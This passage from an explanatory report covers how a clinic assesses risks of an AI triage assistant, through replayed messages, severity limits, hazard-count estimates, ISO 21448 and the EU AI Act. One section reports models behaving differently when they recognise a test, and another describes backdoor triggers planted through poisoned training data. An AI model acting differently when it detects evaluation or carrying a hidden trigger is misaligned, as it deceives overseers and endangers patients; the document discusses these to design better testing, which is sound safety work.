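Real messages are better still for estimating frequency. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. OpenAI used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would reply badly after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, though one was 21 times too low. Before the clinic changes models, it can run last month's messages through the new one without showing anyone its labels. Such a replay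 will probably miss very rare events, since, as Williams and colleagues note, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear among one million.

**Models that recognise a test.** A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked which were tests. It flagged nearly all the conventional tests, but only about one in twenty real conversations. It flagged replayed conversations at a rate much closer to that for real ones. The model seemed to recognise the conventional tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

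A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. It is unclear how often this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

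A triage assistant has less obvious reason to act differently in a test than a model facing questions about its own loyalty, but the precautions are easy to take. The clinic sends test messages through the app at ordinary times of day, with plausible ages and medicines, and leaves out words such as "test patient". It then compares the assistant's error rate on these messages with its error rate on the 50 messages a month that the nurse labels without seeing the assistant's answer. If the assistant does clearly better in the test, the team should trust the error rate based on the nurse's labels.

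### Ranking the events

Once the team has an event's frequency, it can rank the event by frequency times severity. The severity levels from 1 to 5 shouldn't be multiplied this way because, like the other FMEA scores, they give only an order. If the wrong advice page delays the healing of 60 cuts a year, at level 2, the product is 120. If a software update empties every medicines list and kills two patients once in ten years, at level 5, the product is 0.5, so the deaths would rank below the delayed healing.

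Such a score spreads the deaths from the catastrophe over ten years, so they look like a small annual harm that any modest improvement to the advice pages seems to outweigh. Averages in test reports have the same effect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that such reports should show the severity of failures and the rare extremes as well as the mean.

The clinic therefore sets a maximum frequency for each level of severity, as aviation does, and divides the estimated frequency by that maximum. This still multiplies frequency by a weight for severity, but the clinic chooses the weights openly. All the figures below are invented.

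| Event | Estimated frequency | Severity and limit | Frequency ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update empties the medicines lists and two patients die | Up to once in 10 years | Catastrophic: once in 1,000 years | 100 |
| The assistant misses a casually worded emergency, and the patient dies or suffers lasting injury | 1.8 a year | Major: once in 10 years | 18 |
| A man who plans to end his life cancels his appointments, nobody calls, and he dies | Up to once in 2 years | Major: once in 10 years | 5 |
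| The wrong advice page delays the healing of a cut | 60 a year | Significant: 10 a year | 6 |

For the second row, the team assumes that one in ten of the 18 extra missed emergencies ends in death or lasting injury. Two clinicians estimate that share separately from the messages the assistant missed. They don't lower their estimates to account for the nurse's review at five o'clock. The team never adds the rows into a total. Every event above 1 needs a fix or a written reason for waiting, however much the others improve.

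The first and third rows have no usable frequency. The clinic knows of one man who cancelled his appointments in this way, but it doesn't know how many others did so unnoticed. Public incident reports don't provide a frequency either because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate without a record of how much people used the system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends wide bands for such cases, each covering about a factor of ten, with the evidence and assumptions written beside them.

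For the medicines lists, the IT staff estimate a frequency between once in 100 years and once in 10 years. The team ranks the event using the higher frequency because the harm is so great. It then tries the lower frequency, which gives a result of 10 instead of 100. Both results are well above 1, so more research into the frequency wouldn't change the decision. The clinic replaces the weekly check with a program that compares the lists before and after every update and stops the assistant if the lists have emptied.

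For the cancelled appointments, the lower end of the band is once in 20 years, which gives 0.5. Here the decision does depend on the estimate. The team could search two years of old messages for similar cancellations, but that would take longer than the fix it already has, which is to send such requests to the nurse.

Deliberate changes need a different kind of estimate. People can reuse a trick once someone finds it, so its past frequency is a poor guide to how often people will use it. The team therefore assumes the trick is already known and estimates how many people would have a reason to use it.

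## Deciding when the list is long enough and keeping it current

The clinic's team could search for harmful events for years and still miss some. Czarnecki, who compiled the catalogue of road hazards, thinks nobody may ever be able to list every hazard in advance. The best a team can do is search methodically before and after release. It therefore needs a rule for when to pause the search, and it should write that rule before starting, because people who are tired of a task tend to find reasons to call it finished.

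### Signs that the search can stop

**Coverage of a grid.** The guide-word study gave the clinic a grid of 121 combinations, from eleven parameters and eleven guide words. In this invented tally, the analysts rejected 70 combinations with a reason and found events for the other 51, of which 43 have test messages. The team's next task is to write messages for the remaining eight. Such checks often reveal large gaps. For example, *CV-HAZOP* found that standard image sets covered only 12% to 26% of the relevant hazards.

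But a full grid covers only the parameters the team has included. Before the clinic added wording as a parameter, it could have filled every cell and still missed the man with the tight band round his ribs. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) pass on a similar warning that published lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

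Finding few new events per hour of work can be a sign that the list is long enough, but, as with the generated tests, a different method may still find more. Suppose ten hours of exploratory testing produce nine new events, the next ten hours four, and the ten after that one. The nurse then spends ten hours reading messages that patients sent at night and finds five more. The clinic therefore stops only when two different methods in a row, with ten hours each, produce no new event rated major or catastrophic.

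**Overlap between teams.** Two teams that search separately can estimate how much both have missed. In this invented case, team A finds 40 events, team B finds 30, and 20 events are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's events. If it also found half of all the events that exist, its 30 events are half of the total, so the total is 60:

N ≈ (a × b) / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Here a and b are the numbers of events the two teams found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different events, so about 10 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 50 to 70.

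The calculation assumes that the events team A found are no easier for team B to find than any others. That is wrong if the teams think alike. Suppose there are really 100 events, 40 of them obvious and 60 obscure:

| | Obvious events (40) | Obscure events (60) | All events (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Team B finds | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

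The two lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula gives 60 again. That implies 10 unseen events, but there are actually 50. The lists overlap because both teams found the same events easy to identify, even though neither copied from the other. Lists from two language models trained on much the same text could overlap even more.

The estimate can also be too high. A nurse and a software developer working alone may each find events the other would never think of, so their lists will have little in common. The clinic therefore puts a clinician and a technical person on each team and treats the result as a rough minimum.

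Someone also has to decide which descriptions refer to the same event. A lenient judge who counts 24 matches would estimate 50 events in total, with 4 unseen, while a strict judge who counts 15 would estimate 80, with 25 unseen.

### The chance that the next failure is new

The Good–Turing estimate, named after two British codebreakers, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind the team hasn't seen before:

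P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of failures the team has collected, and f₁ is the number of kinds it has seen exactly once. Suppose the clinic has collected 200 failures of 31 kinds, and 12 of those kinds occurred only once. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because any of the 200 failures could have been the last one collected. For 12 of them, the other 199 include no failure of the same kind, so each of those 12 would have been of a new kind if it had come last. About 6% of further failures should therefore be of a new kind too.

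The failures have to come from a random sample of current messages. Generated tests are unsuitable because the search produces many variants of whatever failed last. If 4% of messages get a wrong label, the nurse has to check about 5,000 messages to collect 200 failures, which takes more than 80 hours at a minute each.

A low figure does little to rule out rare disasters. The missing 6% could consist of 60 kinds of failure that each make up 0.1% of the total, and one of them could kill someone.

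### From a complete list to an acceptable risk

Car makers have the same problem, and their safety standard deals with it by assessing how much risk remains. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers harm from systems that aren't faulty in the usual sense but whose specification or performance is inadequate. It sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with clinical examples.

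| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: misspelt messages about fever, which the assistant labels correctly in repeated tests | Area 2: emergencies that patients describe in casual language |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a message in rhyme, which nobody has tested but the assistant would label correctly | Area 3: until the team read about Arkansas, a fever in a man without a spleen |

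Searching moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the system moves them from area 2 to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team could therefore find 50 trivial events and leave most of the risk in area 3.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the work clause by clause as a loop. Engineers first decide how much risk is acceptable. They then test known scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the system whenever the risk is too high. They keep looking for new problems after release, and return to the start of the process when they find one.

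According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard has two conditions for safety. The remaining risk must be below the agreed limit, and no known scenario may expose particular road users to an unreasonable risk. The clinic needs the second condition as much as the first, because its overall error rate was acceptable even though the rate for babies was much higher.

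The standard doesn't provide a measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for the limit: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users. The draft of the vehicle standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives an example of the first. Engineers can compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers already cope with. The clinic can compare the assistant with the receptionist who used to sort the messages. The clinic should keep using that comparison, because a team that compares each version only with the last one may not notice the risk gradually increasing.

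The clinic already has a limit for each event, but many small risks can add up. Thirty events that would each kill or permanently injure someone 0.09 times a year are all within the limit of once in ten years, but together they would harm 2.7 people a year. The team still doesn't add events of different severity together, but it now limits the total at each severity level and reserves part of that limit for events nobody has listed.

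**Testing can't show that the list is long enough.** Suppose the clinic accepts at most one death or lasting injury in ten years from unlisted events. If one in ten missed emergencies causes such harm, the assistant can miss at most one emergency a year for reasons that aren't on the list. The clinic receives 40,000 messages a year (another invented figure), so the limit is one such miss in 40,000 messages. By the rule of three, the nurse would have to check 120,000 messages without finding one to show that the assistant meets this limit. At her present 50 a month, that would take 200 years.

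So the clinic also needs safeguards that work for events nobody has thought of. Every reply in the app, whatever the label, now includes a short list of danger signs and instructions on when to call an ambulance, though this wouldn't save everyone.

### Events that lists tend to miss

Teams usually test one change at a time, but some combinations are dangerous even though each change is harmless alone. A list of 20 changes has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For example, a man writes, "Banged my head on the shed, and me on rat poison, lol." He means warfarin, a blood thinner also used to kill rats, but the clinic's out-of-date medication record doesn't show it. The assistant would know he takes warfarin if he had named it or if the record were correct. With both changes, it treats him as a healthy man with a bump on the head.

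The team can't test every combination of changes, but one message with several changes can cover many pairs at once. The clinic starts with pairs in which one change removes a fact from the records and the other obscures the same fact in the message.

Someone who can alter a model's training data may be able to plant a trigger, so that the model behaves normally except when a particular phrase appears. Ordinary tests will almost never contain that phrase. Neither the overlap estimate nor the Good–Turing estimate would reveal the trigger, since both extrapolate from what testers have found. A team that follows only ISO 21448 won't look for it either, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. The clinic can ask its supplier how it controls its training data, and can have a second model from a different company check the labels.

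Some harms can be seen only across many cases. Suppose the assistant gives borderline messages the less urgent label slightly more often when the patient writes in second-language English. A clinician who read one of these messages would accept the label, but over a year those patients wait longer than others, and some get worse while they wait. Or suppose the assistant is a little too quick to choose *emergency* on the first icy morning of winter. Each label is defensible, but together they leave the town short of ambulances. To find such events, the team has to compare totals between groups and between days.

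### What an entry records

Safety engineers commonly keep the results of their search in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues want a register to include the scope and assumptions behind each risk, how the team identified it, and a dated history of changes. If the assumptions aren't written down, the team may not notice when one of them stops being true.

Each entry also needs one named owner with the authority to restrict the assistant or switch it off. If the owner is a committee, or a developer who has to ask permission first, patients may keep using a faulty system while people discuss it.

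This is the clinic's finished entry for casually worded emergencies. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A patient describes an emergency in slang or as a joke, and the assistant doesn't label it *emergency* |
| Type of change | Phrasing |
| Expected response | The same label as for a plain description of the same symptoms |
| Consequence | The patient stays at home and dies or suffers lasting injury (major) |
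| How the team found it | Generated tests about chest pain |
| Evidence | In 400 pairs, the assistant missed 8 plain messages and 20 casual ones; neutral rewrites did no worse than the originals |
| Assumptions | 600 casual emergencies a year; one in ten missed emergencies ends in death or lasting injury |
| Risk before the fix | 1.8 people harmed a year, 18 times the limit |
| Fix | A second model rereads every message without an *emergency* label and sends possible emergencies to the nurse; when the clinic is closed, the app tells the patient to call an ambulance |
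| Retest | No misses in 400 new casual messages |
| Remaining risk | Up to 0.45 people harmed a year, 4.5 times the limit |
| Decision | Stay in use until 1 June while the team tests 1,400 more messages, because the receptionist missed more of these emergencies when she sorted by hand |
| Owner | The senior nurse; her deputy when she is away |
| Next review | 1 June, or after any change to either model, the instructions or the app |
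| History | 12 January: added. 3 February: rated. 2 March: fixed and retested |

The entry stays open even though the retest found no misses in 400 messages. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 4.5 of the 600 casual emergencies a year. The team needs 1,800 messages without a miss, each from a different original, to bring that upper bound down to one miss a year.

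### When to reopen the list

Some changes should always lead to a review, and the team does most of the work before the change reaches patients.

| What has changed | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The model | Runs every test pair again and compares the results with the old model's |
| The standing instructions | Runs every test pair again and checks that the app can read the replies |
| A data source, such as patients' diagnoses | Applies the guide words to it and tests messages with that data missing or out of date |
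| The users, as when a branch opens | Tries the assistant for a month without showing anyone its labels |
| An incident or near miss, at the clinic or elsewhere | Tells the owner the same day and looks for the same trigger in other entries |
| Nothing for six months | Rereads the list and checks every assumption |

The clinic also sends the same 50 test messages through the app every night to catch unannounced updates. If the labels suddenly differ from the usual pattern, the team treats the model as new.

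Between reviews, the team watches for changes in the input and for signs of harm. It tracks how many messages come from each age group and branch, how many fall outside the application boundary, and how often staff change a label. It also asks the local hospital how many patients arrived within two days of getting a *self-care* label. That count includes patients who never complained and whose messages nobody reread.

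Staff need to know the normal range for a daily count, or they will react to random variation. Suppose the clinic gets 110 messages a day and 60% of them usually get *self-care*. By chance alone, that share would stay between about 46% and 74% on all but one day a year, so a day at 80% is a reason to look at the messages. A share within that range is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a fault that affects two babies would barely change it.

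After release, the team should also check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes among the tasks in ISO 21448. For example, the clinic assumed that 30% of emergency messages are casual. If the share turns out to be 45%, the estimated harm from that event rises by half, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

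### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a chatbot that judges the urgency of mental health crises is high-risk, while software that only schedules medical appointments doesn't fall under the same category. If the clinic were in Dublin, its assistant would probably be high-risk, since it decides which patients need an ambulance.

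The law doesn't demand a complete list of risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider (broadly, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse
- reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole
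- test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it has set in advance
- consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups
- review and update this work regularly for as long as the system is in use

The article leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so the clinic would still have to set and defend its own limits.

Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, deals with changes in input more directly. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A system that keeps learning after release needs protection against feedback loops, in which its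 biased outputs influence its later inputs. The article sets no figure for robustness.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emergency triage. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of products under other EU safety laws, which could include the clinic's assistant if regulators treat it as a medical device. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

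Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives 2 September 2027 as the deadline for a template for that plan.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, describes a new European standard, EN 18228, that turns Article 9 into a step-by-step process. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European AI standards is continuing.

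The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks, which include language models. Its second part, from 2023, is about formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output stays within bounds for a range of inputs. These proofs generally require access to the network's internal numbers, so a clinic that rents a commercial model can't produce them. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks in general, is more practical for the clinic. It recommends looking for possible events in incident reports on similar systems, studies of how people use them, and interviews with experts.

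### Where practice falls short

Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Many leading developers' safety frameworks focus more on what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, than on where and how people use it. A clinic is therefore unlikely to learn from a developer's safety report how the model handles messages about babies.

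Developers also tend to set limits on a model's capabilities rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, by contrast, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability limit has no such link to an accident, so it is harder to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. Many AI safeguards are also so new that there is little evidence of how well they work in use.

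Monitoring after release is weak too. Developers publish little about who uses their models and for what, reports of faults follow no common format, and most reporting is voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues looked for unsolved problems in the literature and didn't survey organisations, so their paper can't show how common each failing is. It also concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, and hospitals or car makers with long experience of safety work may do better.

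A clinic can't fix its supplier's monitoring, but it can put some of what it needs in the contract. The supplier should announce model changes in advance, keep the old version available while the clinic runs its tests, and pass on any dangerous failures that other customers report.
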